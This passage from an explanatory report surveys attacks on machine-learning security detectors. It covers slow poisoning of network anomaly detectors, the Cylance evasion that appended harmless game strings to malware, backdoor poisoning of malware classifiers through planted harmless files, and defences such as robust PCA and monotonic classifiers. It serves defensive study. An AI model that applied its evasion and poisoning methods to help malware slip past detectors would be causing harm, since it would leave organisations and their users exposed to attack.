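These multi-week results come from synthetic traffic. The researchers fitted a model of daily and weekly cycles to Abilene flows and used it to generate weeks with the same statistical properties. They did this because the real traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. Nelson argues that stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a successful attack there suggests that real networks are vulnerable too. That conclusion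 seems right, but the exact evasion rates may not carry over, and attackers may have little reason to poison a detector that already performs poorly on real traffic.

### Replacing variance with a robust measure

ANTIDOTE, the researchers' replacement detector, keeps the same overall design but changes how it measures spread. Ordinary PCA finds directions with high variance, which a few extreme values can dominate because variance squares each deviation. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40 but the MAD is still 1. An attacker must control half of the data to move the MAD arbitrarily far.

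No efficient method finds the exact directions that maximise the MAD, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It also centres the data on a type of median instead of the mean. ANTIDOTE sets its alert threshold by modelling the residuals with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution, and estimates that distribution from medians too.

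On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as ordinary PCA. In the single-week attacks, its evasion rate was about half PCA's at any given level of chaff. The table compares the two under slow poisoning.

| Weekly growth in traffic on the target links | Evasion with ordinary PCA | Evasion with ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises over many weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks |
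| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The faster attacks eventually failed against ANTIDOTE because their growing chaff stood out increasingly, and the cleaning step discarded most of it. In the slowest attacks, ANTIDOTE consistently rejected only about 9% of the chaff, and evasion rose slowly before apparently levelling off.

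All of these attacks were designed against PCA. The all-knowing attacker did best against PCA but worst against ANTIDOTE, because the chaff was optimised for PCA. The halved evasion rate was therefore measured against attackers who had not adapted to ANTIDOTE. Nelson leaves open what the best attack on ANTIDOTE would be, though he thinks it unlikely that any attack could ruin its performance completely.

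### How far an attacker can move a centre

The PCA experiments show that slow poisoning works, but they give no formula for the effort it takes. For a simpler detector, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, derived one. A centroid detector represents each item as a point, keeps the average c of past points, and raises an alert if a new point x is further from the average than a fixed radius r:

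alert if ‖x − c‖ > r

This is very simple, but intrusion detectors use it because it is fast. The detector is online, so it updates the centre after each accepted point. The attacker has an exploit that lies outside the radius and wants to move the centre until the exploit falls inside. They know the algorithm and all the training data, and can add points but not alter existing ones.

Each attack point must lie within the radius, or the detector will reject it. The attacker's best choice is always a point on the boundary, in the direction of the exploit. The centre then moves a little in that direction and the boundary moves with it, so the next attack point can be slightly closer to the exploit. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement, D, which is the distance the centre has moved towards the exploit divided by the radius.

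If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point joins n existing points and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Each new point shifts the average less than the last, because the average includes more data. Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance, and this derivation confirms it.

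If instead the detector gives every new point the same weight, 1/n, and reduces the weight of old data to make room, each attack point moves the centre by the same amount:

D = i/n

A detector that stores n points and replaces one at random each time gives the same result on average.

Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points. The table gives the number of attack points needed for various displacements.

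| Distance to move the centre | If the detector keeps all data | If it replaces old data at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

For five radii, the figure in the middle column is 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 147,000 points, nearly 30 times the number needed for the constant-rate detector. The true number is about 75 points higher because the logarithm is an upper limit on displacement.

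The top row matters more in practice than the bottom one. All 20 real types of web exploit that Kloft and Laskov measured lay less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, keeping all the data forces the attacker to send only 17 more points. None of these exploits looked different enough from normal traffic for the exponential protection to apply.

Both formulas also assume that the attacker supplies every point during the attack, so no honest traffic pulls the centre back. A displacement of five radii would be hard to miss on a working network, because any displacement above two radii puts all the original normal traffic outside the boundary, and the detector would flag every honest request.

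Replacing the stored point nearest to each new one preserves the variety of a detector's data but does not stop the attack. In simulations with 100 stored points, displacement grew linearly. The attack was slow when each point had only a few dimensions, but with 100 dimensions it was nearly as fast as against constant-rate replacement. On real web traffic, the attacker had to construct byte strings that approximated the ideal points, which roughly halved the speed of the attack. The attack still succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the initial data.

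### Adapting quickly makes the detector easier to steer

Keeping all the data protects the centre from distant exploits, but it also prevents the detector from keeping up with changes in honest traffic. If normal traffic shifts by much less than the radius, a constant-rate detector with n = 1,000 moves 95% of the way to the new average after about 3,000 honest points. A detector that started with 1,000 points and keeps everything needs 19,000. If it has already collected 100,000 points, it needs 1.9 million, and by then the traffic has probably changed again.

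Slow adaptation also hinders attackers. Moving the centre of the 100,000-point detector by five radii takes at least 14.7 million attack points, while the constant-rate detector requires only 5,000, however long it has been running. A detector cannot use its update rule alone to distinguish an attacker's points from the first signs of a legitimate change in traffic.

Changing n, the amount of remembered data, does not remove this conflict. A constant-rate detector needs about 3n honest points to catch up with a small shift, and an attacker needs 5n points to move it by five radii, so doubling n doubles both numbers. A company can choose n to suit how fast its traffic changes, but extra resistance slows adaptation in the same proportion.

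The backbone detector is at the fast end of this trade-off because each week's model depends only on the previous week's traffic. Training on several months of traffic would dilute each week's chaff, but Abilene's traffic changed so much over six months that old data might have described current traffic badly. ANTIDOTE instead limits the influence of extreme points, without keeping data for longer. This helps less when the attacker is patient enough to avoid extremes.

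### Capping the attacker's share

Limiting the fraction of updates that an attacker can supply gives a stronger guarantee than keeping old data. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from honest traffic otherwise. Attack points push the centre outwards, while honest points pull it back, and the pull strengthens as the centre moves further away. For a constant-rate detector, Kloft and Laskov show that the expected displacement after i points of both kinds is

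E(D) = [ 1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i ] × ν/(1−ν)

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as i grows, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), no matter how long the attacker continues. An attacker who controls 5% of the updates can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one who controls half of them can move it by one radius. To move it by five radii, the attacker needs more than five sixths of the updates.

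Solving the formula for the attacker's share of traffic gives the minimum needed for a particular exploit. To test it, the researchers used 2,950 normal requests to a web server at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types from the Metasploit penetration-testing toolkit. They set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests. For one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2%. In simulation, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Across all 20 types, the minimum share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

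On a busy site, 5% of all requests is a lot for one attacker to send, but on a quiet internal server it may be only a few requests an hour. The operator also has to enforce the cap without knowing which requests come from the attacker. A limit per address would help, but an attacker can use many addresses, just as they can use many accounts to get around a cap on spam reports per account.

The guarantee also assumes that honest points arrive independently from a fixed distribution whose average is the detector's starting centre, and that the detector accepts all of them. Honest traffic that drifts breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, yet drift is the reason for replacing old data. If honest traffic moves towards the exploit, the attacker has less distance to cover. The formula also gives an average outcome, although the variation around it becomes small when n is large.

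*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) adds a bound for a detector with a limited false positive rate. Moving the centre away from honest traffic leaves more of that traffic outside the boundary, so a rise in false alarms can reveal the attack. This should work best against large displacements. For the small displacements that real exploits needed, its value depends on how much honest traffic lies close to the boundary. Operators also need a reliable way to tell false alarms from real ones, which is difficult at the alert volumes described earlier. Statistical tests for drift, covered in a later section, face a related problem.

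### Neural networks that retrain continually

Many newer intrusion detectors are neural networks, which tend to lose what they learned earlier if they train only on new data. Designers often prevent this with a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they mix into each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes this buffer as a target for label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of training items but not their contents. A mislabelled example in the buffer is reused at every later update, so the damage accumulates, whereas a bad point in a constant-rate centroid detector loses influence as new points arrive. Restoring an earlier model will not solve the problem if the operator then retrains it from the same buffer.

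*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, instead describes continually trained models as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained once. The two claims are compatible because a single bad batch may fade over later updates, but bad examples in the buffer do not. The survey lists poisoning spread gradually over several learning cycles as a subject for future research, even though the backbone study tested a form of it in 2009.

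A cap on the attacker's share of the training data must apply to each update as well as to the total. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn a sequence of tasks without storing old examples, and an attacker who can reach the data for only one task. According to the paper, most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. In a detector that retrains weekly, an attacker who supplied 2% of a year's data could have supplied all of one week's. The paper supports a cap on each update, but it covers continual learning in general and does not measure the risk to a network monitor.

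Even a strict cap may not protect neural networks. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) poisoned as little as 0.001% of the training data, or 10 records in a million, to plant backdoors in detectors that classify network flows. The detectors performed almost normally on clean traffic, and the attacks had high success rates. Unlike an attacker who shifts a centroid, one who plants a backdoor must include a trigger in later traffic. But the exploits in the centroid experiments all required at least 5% of the data, which is 5,000 times as much. A few points can barely move a centroid because it is an average, whereas a neural network can learn a separate response to a rare pattern.

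To find such backdoors, Spelter and colleagues make small, constrained changes to the inputs to locate the features a trigger relies on. They also compare the suspect detector's behaviour with that of a distilled baseline, which is a model trained to reproduce the outputs of the detector or a related model. The operator can then remove the suspicious training data or prune the neurons involved.

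## An endpoint malware classifier evaded by adding harmless content

Attackers can also evade a learned component without touching its training data. Malware authors are well placed to do this because they control the whole program file before it reaches an endpoint. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), a post by the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber, describes such an attack on CylancePROTECT, an endpoint scanner from BlackBerry Cylance. Adding text from a harmless program to a malicious file usually got the file past the scanner.

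CylancePROTECT's machine-learning model took precedence over its signatures and hand-written rules. In Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said that the company retrained its models only about every six months. Infrequent updates were a selling point because customers did not need new signatures whenever malware changed, but they also gave attackers months to study the same model.

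### What the model measured

CylancePROTECT extracted properties from each Windows program file, such as the number and names of its sections, the functions it imported and the strings of readable text it contained. The software turned these properties into 7,000 numerical features. A neural network converted the features into 256 numbers, then into another 256, and finally into one score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

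Many of the 7,000 features depended on strings, and each string the software recognised raised or lowered one or more features. Most other properties of a file are awkward for an attacker to change. Reducing the number of sections, for example, takes work specific to each program. But an attacker can add strings that the program never uses, and the program will run exactly as before.

The scanner also had a list of exceptions that could override the network. It compared each file with a few dozen groups of known programs and treated a close match as known to be harmless or malicious. One group belonged to a popular online game. The comparison used thousands of features, so malware could hardly pass as the game. But Skylight's researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to recognise such programs as harmless, and that the network might now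 give too much weight to their strings. Adding text from the game to malware did make the network more likely to rate it as harmless. The researchers' explanation for this bias is still a guess, though Permeh conceded to Vice that the model may have overestimated the attributes of good files.

### The test results and the fix

The added text raised the score of one version of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −852 to +999. All ten programs on a list of the most common malware for May 2019 passed. About 84% of 384 other malicious files passed, and Vice reports that the average score rose from −920 to +630. With more of the same text, 88.5% passed. The researchers also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, which did not stop it.

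BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal", saying that the technique bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company's own tests produced a success rate of 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. CERT/CC considered the attacker's effort low at either rate. An attacker who can test several malicious programs needs only one that gets past the classifier.

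BlackBerry Cylance changed its cloud scoring within three days of the disclosure and sent the fix to endpoints automatically. It added tampering checks to its feature-extraction software, made the model detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to test the updated product. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's technique and some others. BlackBerry Cylance's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every variation, but doesn't state how many samples SE Labs tested.

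The SE Labs test is reasonable evidence that the fix stopped the published attack, but weaker evidence about new attacks on the same model. CERT/CC expected the patch to block Skylight's strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. CERT/CC based this on attacks against image recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition, but it had not been able to check the enterprise edition.

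In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said that Cylance could quickly block the known strings, but that attackers would easily get around the block. A lasting fix would require Cylance to rely much less on strings, retrain the model and validate it again. He suspected that this would be hard because the bias helped prevent false positives on games. Cylance had apparently been getting these, and a model that gave less weight to the games' strings might start flagging them again.

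### Why harmless text can outweigh malicious code

Take a toy classifier that adds up points and raises an alarm at a score of 2 or more. A program's malicious features are worth +4, and each harmless string is worth −0.5. The program scores 4 and the classifier flags it. After the attacker adds five harmless strings, the score is

4 − (5 × 0.5) = 1.5

and the file passes. The malicious features are all still there, but harmless evidence has outweighed them.

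Lowering the alarm threshold from 2 to 1 hardly helps, because the attacker then needs only seven strings instead of five. Limiting the total points that harmless strings can subtract works better, and BlackBerry Cylance's check for disproportionate weight may do something similar. With a limit of 1.5 points, the program above never scores less than 2.5, so it is still detected at a threshold of 2. But malware whose malicious features add up to only 3 points can still lower its score to 1.5 and evade detection.

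Real models have thousands of features, but many of them add evidence in the same way. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that the first layer of an ordinary neural network adds up a contribution from each feature present, just as a linear classifier does. Harmless features can therefore cancel malicious ones before later layers process them. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could use the same attack to get past filters, by adding words common in legitimate mail.

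### Classifiers that harmless features cannot lower

The toy classifier becomes immune to added strings if no feature may lower the score. The program's score then stays at 4 however much harmless text the attacker adds. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a malware detector on this principle. A classifier f is monotonic if

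x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x and x′ are lists of feature values and x ≤ x′ means that no value in x is greater than the corresponding value in x′. If attackers can only increase feature values, they cannot lower the score, even if they know everything about the model.

The guarantee depends on choosing features that attackers can easily change in only one direction. Malware can import extra library functions it never uses, but it usually needs the ones it already imports. Incer and colleagues therefore kept imports as features, along with file operations and changes to the Windows registry. They dropped network addresses, header metadata and other features that attackers can change at will. They kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector, which left about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

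A classifier can still use evidence that a file is harmless if attackers cannot forge that evidence. Incer and colleagues used a feature that equals 1 when a file lacks a digital signature from a given trusted company, such as Microsoft, and 0 when it has one. Attackers can remove a signature, but this raises the file's malware score, and they cannot easily obtain a trusted company's signature. A vendor in Cylance's position could recognise a game by its publisher's signature instead of its strings, provided the publisher's signing key stays secret.

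*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect this structure by proving that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features. It also notes that common features such as histograms are typically not monotonic. For example, if a histogram records the proportion of each byte value in a file, adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of all the others.

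Microsoft uses monotonic models in its Defender security software and credits the Berkeley paper by Incer and colleagues with the idea. According to Microsoft, attackers routinely add clean features to malware to mislead ordinary models. Its monotonic models use only malicious features, so attackers must remove some of those features to evade them. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to running programs. Each new line in a log of the program's behaviour can raise the estimated probability of malware but not lower it, so later harmless activity cannot cancel out earlier malicious activity.

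### What the guarantee costs

Harmless evidence helps a classifier avoid false positives, but a monotonic classifier can't use most of it. Suppose the toy classifier examines a legitimate installer whose changes to system settings add 3 to its score. Ten harmless strings bring the score down to −2, so the original version passes the installer. The monotonic version scores it at 3 and raises a false alarm. The vendor can raise the threshold to 3.5, but the classifier will then miss any malware that scores between 2 and 3.5.

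Incer and colleagues measured the loss in detection on 1.1 million programs that the VirusTotal service had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained classifiers on earlier scans and tested them on later ones. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% at 1.0%. The monotonic classifier also used only half the features, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the monotonic rule.

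A company can recover most of the lost detection by running both classifiers and flagging any file that either one flags. In one combination, the monotonic classifier detected 56% of malware by itself and the pair detected 73%, with a false positive rate of about 1%. An attacker who only adds features could hide the other 17%, but not the 56%. Requiring both classifiers to flag a file would remove the monotonic classifier's guarantee.

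The guarantee covers only malware that the monotonic classifier already detects. The classifier misses 38% of malware on average, and that malware gets through without any attack on the classifier. An attacker might also remove a malicious feature, find another way to get the same result, or steal a trusted company's signing key. Monotonicity does not protect the training data, so attackers may still poison it, as a later section describes.

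A monotonic model also becomes outdated, so it needs an update loop as much as an ordinary one does. The one that Incer and colleagues trained on scans up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware in the scans that came next, but 44% in scans from June 2014. Over the same period, its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%, and the ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%.

### Changes that keep the program working

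Defenders can rely on attackers mostly adding features, because removing code may break malware. Much early work on evasion ignored this constraint and directly changed the feature values given to the classifier. The changed values might describe an impossible program, such as one that sends text messages without the permission and code to do so.

In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack on real programs must meet, and Herzog and colleagues use the same four. The attacker must have a practical way to make each change, and the program must still do what it did before. The modified program must look plausible, and the changes must survive any processing the defender applies before classification, such as removing code that can never run.

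These conditions make attacks harder to construct, but they do not protect a detector by themselves. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The code needed to make each transplant work added further features, some of which could make the app look more suspicious. The attack had to account for these side effects, but it still produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations tested.

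The same conditions affect adversarial training, in which a defender creates evasive examples, labels them malicious and trains the model on them. If the examples are only altered lists of numbers, the model may learn to resist files that could never exist while remaining weak against ones that could. Labelling impossible files as malicious may also push the decision boundary into areas where legitimate programs lie. Building working examples avoids this problem but takes more effort, and the model is still trained only on the kinds of attack the defender thought to include.

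*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that earlier attempts to retrain malware classifiers on adversarial examples had drastically increased their false positive rates. The paper keeps false positives low by training against only small changes to a PDF's internal structure, measured with a distance designed for that structure. The training does not cover attacks that make larger changes.

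### Recent results on later malware

Herzog and colleagues recently tested both monotonic classifiers and retraining on attacks. They used 224,965 Android apps from the Google Play store, dated between 2021 and 2024, and counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. They trained every detector on apps from 2021. Each month after that, the detector scored the new apps and was retrained using labels for the 400 it was least certain about. The reported results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

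The paper's detector, MalSets, is monotonic but treats features differently from earlier designs. A small neural network turns each feature of an app into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature produces. A final layer with no negative weights then turns these maximums into a score. Adding a feature can never lower any of the maximums.

Taking maximums also reduces false alarms on large apps. If a harmless app has 30 slightly suspicious features that each score 0.1 on the same measure, their sum is 3 but their maximum is only 0.1. MalSets was slightly more accurate with maximums than with sums.

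The other main difference is that MalSets can use features it has never seen. Most Android detectors in the test recognised only 10,000 features chosen during training, which covered about 27% of a typical app's features in the test period. MalSets represents each feature's name with a general text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, so an unfamiliar name still provides evidence. Using unfamiliar features matters more for monotonic classifiers, because they must score a harmless app at least as high as a piece of malware if the app contains every feature they recognise in the malware. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this problem affects 32% of malware with the fixed feature list but only 3% with the open one.

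The attacker in the table knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app, choosing the most effective piece at each step. Evasion is the share of previously detected malware that the classifier missed after these additions. The last two columns show results when the monthly retraining also included the modified apps. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the share of malicious apps that are flagged.

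| Detector | F1 with no attack | Evasion without retraining on attacks | F1 under attack, with retraining | Evasion with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1% | 100% | 9.1% | 80.7% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% | 55.4% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| MalSets design without the monotonic layer | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
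| Monotonic decision trees, based on Incer and colleagues | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |

The zeros for the monotonic detectors follow from their design, since the attacks could only add features. Their loss of accuracy is more informative. The monotonic rule reduced MalSets' F1 from 48.1% to 38.4%, about a fifth, while the older monotonic trees lost more than a third compared with LightGBM. MalSets still performed about as well as several ordinary detectors when nobody was attacking, and it performed much better than those detectors under attack.

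Retraining on attacked apps greatly helped some detectors. The version of MalSets without the monotonic layer almost matched the full version under attack, with an F1 of 36.7%, and was far more accurate without an attack. But in that test, the attacker stopped adding code as soon as an app passed, which often left the detector uncertain about the app. The apps it was uncertain about were the ones that received labels, so the detector learned from them.

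Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was harmless and so would not select it for labelling. Against this attacker, the version without the monotonic layer fell to an F1 of 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Retraining on attacks works only if the update loop finds them, and an attacker who knows how the loop selects items can try to avoid selection.

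An F1 of 38.4% is still low. A detector with that F1 and equal precision and recall would miss more than 60% of malware, and more than 60% of its alerts would be false. The researchers calculated the effects of added code from stored measurements of its features instead of building and running every modified app. Their text encoder was a commercial model from OpenAI, but three older encoders did about as well in the version without the monotonic layer, so the results probably do not depend on the choice of encoder.

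The results may not fully apply to Windows malware, where detectors also use byte histograms and header values and attackers often compress or encrypt a program's code. Herzog and colleagues excluded attacks that remove or disguise features, though they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible.

### Whether real attackers need these methods

Many studies of evasion assume an attacker who knows the model and calculates the best change to make. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues (2022), argues that real attackers use simpler tactics and that defenders should consider what an attack costs. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would move a model's score fastest.) Their phishing study, described earlier, supports this, since the attackers used simple image edits. Building a defence against optimised attacks may waste effort if nobody uses such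 attacks, and the defence may also detect ordinary malware less often, as the monotonic classifiers did.

The Cylance attack fits that argument in most respects. Ashkenazy and Zini did not calculate gradients and said they had no expertise in AI. They studied how the product worked, found one feature type that was easy to change, and tried changing it. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week. But they were skilled at reverse engineering, and an ordinary criminal might not have found the weakness. CERT/CC was concerned that unsophisticated attackers could use it once someone else had found it.

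Simple attacks can also exploit the weakness that monotonic classifiers remove. In the Android tests, one simulated attacker added random pieces of harmless code, knowing only whether the detector still flagged the app. On average, this evaded the non-monotonic detectors 62% of the time, compared with 96% for the attacker who knew the model. Real attackers may succeed less often, because the random additions did not have to meet all the limits on realistic changes. But the result suggests that a defence against added content is useful even if attackers never analyse a model, as does Microsoft's observation that attackers routinely add clean features to malware.

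How much accuracy a vendor should give up depends on how common such attacks are. Suppose attackers add harmless content to some share a of malware, and every such sample evades the ordinary classifier. Using the rounded detection rates from Incer and colleagues, the two arrangements detect

ordinary classifier alone: 74% × (1 − a)

ordinary and monotonic together: 73% − 17% × a

The pair detects more malware than the ordinary classifier alone once a exceeds about 2%. A monotonic classifier alone, which detects 61.9% against the ordinary classifier's 74.6%, does better only once a exceeds about 17%. If attacks of this kind are rare, a vendor has little reason to replace its ordinary classifier, but adding a monotonic one beside it reduces detection hardly at all. The phishing study's share of about 2% is a poor guide to a because it comes from a different kind of product.

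Apruzzese and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to attacks that a monotonic classifier doesn't protect against. An attacker who can easily disguise a malicious feature, or deliver the malware as a script that the scanner doesn't examine, doesn't need to add harmless content. Ashkenazy and Zini recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and checking its verdicts with older methods. CERT/CC advised companies to have a mail server, web proxy or network monitor examine downloaded files as well, so that a file that evades the endpoint model still has to pass another check.

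## Malware classifiers trained on samples that attackers can submit

Text from a harmless game helped malware get past CylancePROTECT because the model had already learned to associate that text with harmless files. An attacker who can add files to a vendor's training set can create such an association and then exploit it.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) explains that vendors accept files from strangers because a classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to perform well. Harmless software is particularly hard to cover because it includes companies' custom programs, many versions of popular products and the output of different compilers.

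### Where the files and labels come from

Vendors get many of their files from shared platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and have dozens of antivirus engines scan it. A vendor acquires the files with the engines' verdicts and adds a smaller set of programs that its own staff have vetted. Vendors also collect files from honeypots and from the millions of customer machines that run their products, according to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). An attacker can therefore submit a file by opening it on a machine with the vendor's software installed.

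The vendor then needs a rule for turning verdicts into labels. In EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, every file labelled malicious had been flagged by at least 40 engines. Yang and colleagues labelled an Android app malicious if four or more engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three.

These rules treat each verdict as separate evidence, but an engine trained on other engines' verdicts may repeat their mistakes. Suppose three engines wrongly flag a harmless installer. A company that requires four verdicts discards the file. Another vendor requires only two, as Herzog and colleagues did for their Android apps, so it trains its engine on the installer as malware, and the engine starts to flag it. The installer now has four verdicts, although nobody has examined it again, and the first company labels it malicious too.

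A threshold of 40 makes this less likely, but it leaves out malware that few engines recognise yet. Under the rule for harmless files, if no engine detects a new piece of malware on its first day, a vendor that labels it that day will train on it as harmless.

### The VirusTotal case

A case study in MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes someone flooding a shared platform with files. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the finding to McAfee's threat research team. The team noticed an unusual rise in one ransomware family and found that many samples had reached the platform within a short time. According to a copy of ATLAS's forerunner hosted by Hack Liberty, the samples contained equivalent strings, shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites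 a program's code, to turn one original file into many variants.

Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors classified them as ransomware. This is good evidence that multiple vendors could label files malicious that nobody had properly checked. It does not show whether the vendors copied each other or their engines independently recognised the same leftover code.

The evidence that the files damaged a model is much weaker. In Hack Liberty's copy, an early version of the case lists poisoning of the vendors' models as the last step and gives "None" as the source. A later version states only that the samples poisoned the dataset the models use. Neither version gives a classifier's error rate before and after the submissions, or names a product that began to miss malware or block legitimate programs. The uploader's motive is also unclear, because someone testing how well antivirus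 engines recognise altered files would have left much the same traces. The case documents suspicious submissions and questionable labels but no measured harm to a deployed model, although Vassilev and colleagues list it among real poisoning campaigns.

### Harmless files that teach a model to pass malware

Severi and colleagues demonstrated a more targeted attack through submissions. The attacker adds a chosen pattern of feature values to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label the programs harmless, and the vendor trains its model on them. The model learns to associate the pattern with harmless software, so the attacker adds the same pattern to malware to get it classified as harmless. Unlike Nelson's pseudospam attack, which needed users to mislabel mail, this attack works even if every label is correct.

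To choose the pattern, the attacker trains a classifier on similar data and applies SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature value in a file pushed the model's score towards malicious or harmless. The attacker picks the features with the most influence overall and then chooses a value for each. One method chooses the value v that minimises

1/c(v) + Σ |S(v)|

where c(v) is how often the value occurs and the sum adds up the sizes of its SHAP values across the training files. This favours values that are not too rare but have little influence on the model so far, so the planted files face little contrary evidence. The researchers call the method CountAbsSHAP. An alternative, MinPopulation, simply takes the rarest value.

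Most of the tests used EMBER, which has 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious. Planting 1% meant planting 6,000 files. The researchers attacked LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, and a neural network called EmberNN. They also attacked published classifiers for PDFs and Android apps. The last column of the table gives the share of previously detected malware that went undetected once it carried the pattern.

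| Classifier | Features the attacker could change | Features in the pattern | Share of training files planted | Malware that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Windows | Any | 8 | 1% | Over 97% |
| EmberNN, Windows | Any | 32 | 1% | 95% |
| EmberNN, Windows | Any | 128 | 1% | 99% |
| LightGBM, Windows | 17 editable ones | 17 | 1% | 44% |
| EmberNN, Windows | 17 editable ones | 17 | 1% | 59% |
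| Random forest, PDF | Limited by the editing tool | 30 | 1.5% | 79% |
| Linear classifier, Android | Permissions and hardware listed by the app | 30 | 2% | 57% |

The rows with 17 features are more realistic for Windows. Most of EMBER's 2,351 features are hashes of strings and other contents, which an attacker cannot easily set to a chosen value. Only 35 can be edited directly, and 17 of those can change without affecting one another. In the unrestricted LightGBM tests, the attacks lowered accuracy on the normal test set by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the backdoor.

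Severi and colleagues also built a tool that writes the pattern into real Windows programs. They tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files for each model and ran the modified files in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing programs. Every harmless program that the tool could modify kept its harmless label. The malware still worked in 61% to 66% of cases. After accounting for files that the tool could not modify, they estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of harmless programs and 47% of malware. Attackers can raise these rates by writing software to suit the pattern.

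The attacker must know which features the vendor's model uses, though not necessarily the model itself. The weakest attacker tested had a substitute model and a fifth of the training data, and used only the editable features. This attacker reduced detection of marked malware by about 11% after planting 1% of the files, and by about 40% after planting 4%.

### Filtering out the planted files

A pattern made of unusual values has a strong effect on the model but makes the planted files stand out. To avoid this, Severi and colleagues designed a "combined" attack. It selects a feature value common in harmless files, keeps only the files that have it, selects the next value from those files, and repeats. The finished pattern therefore already occurs in real harmless software.

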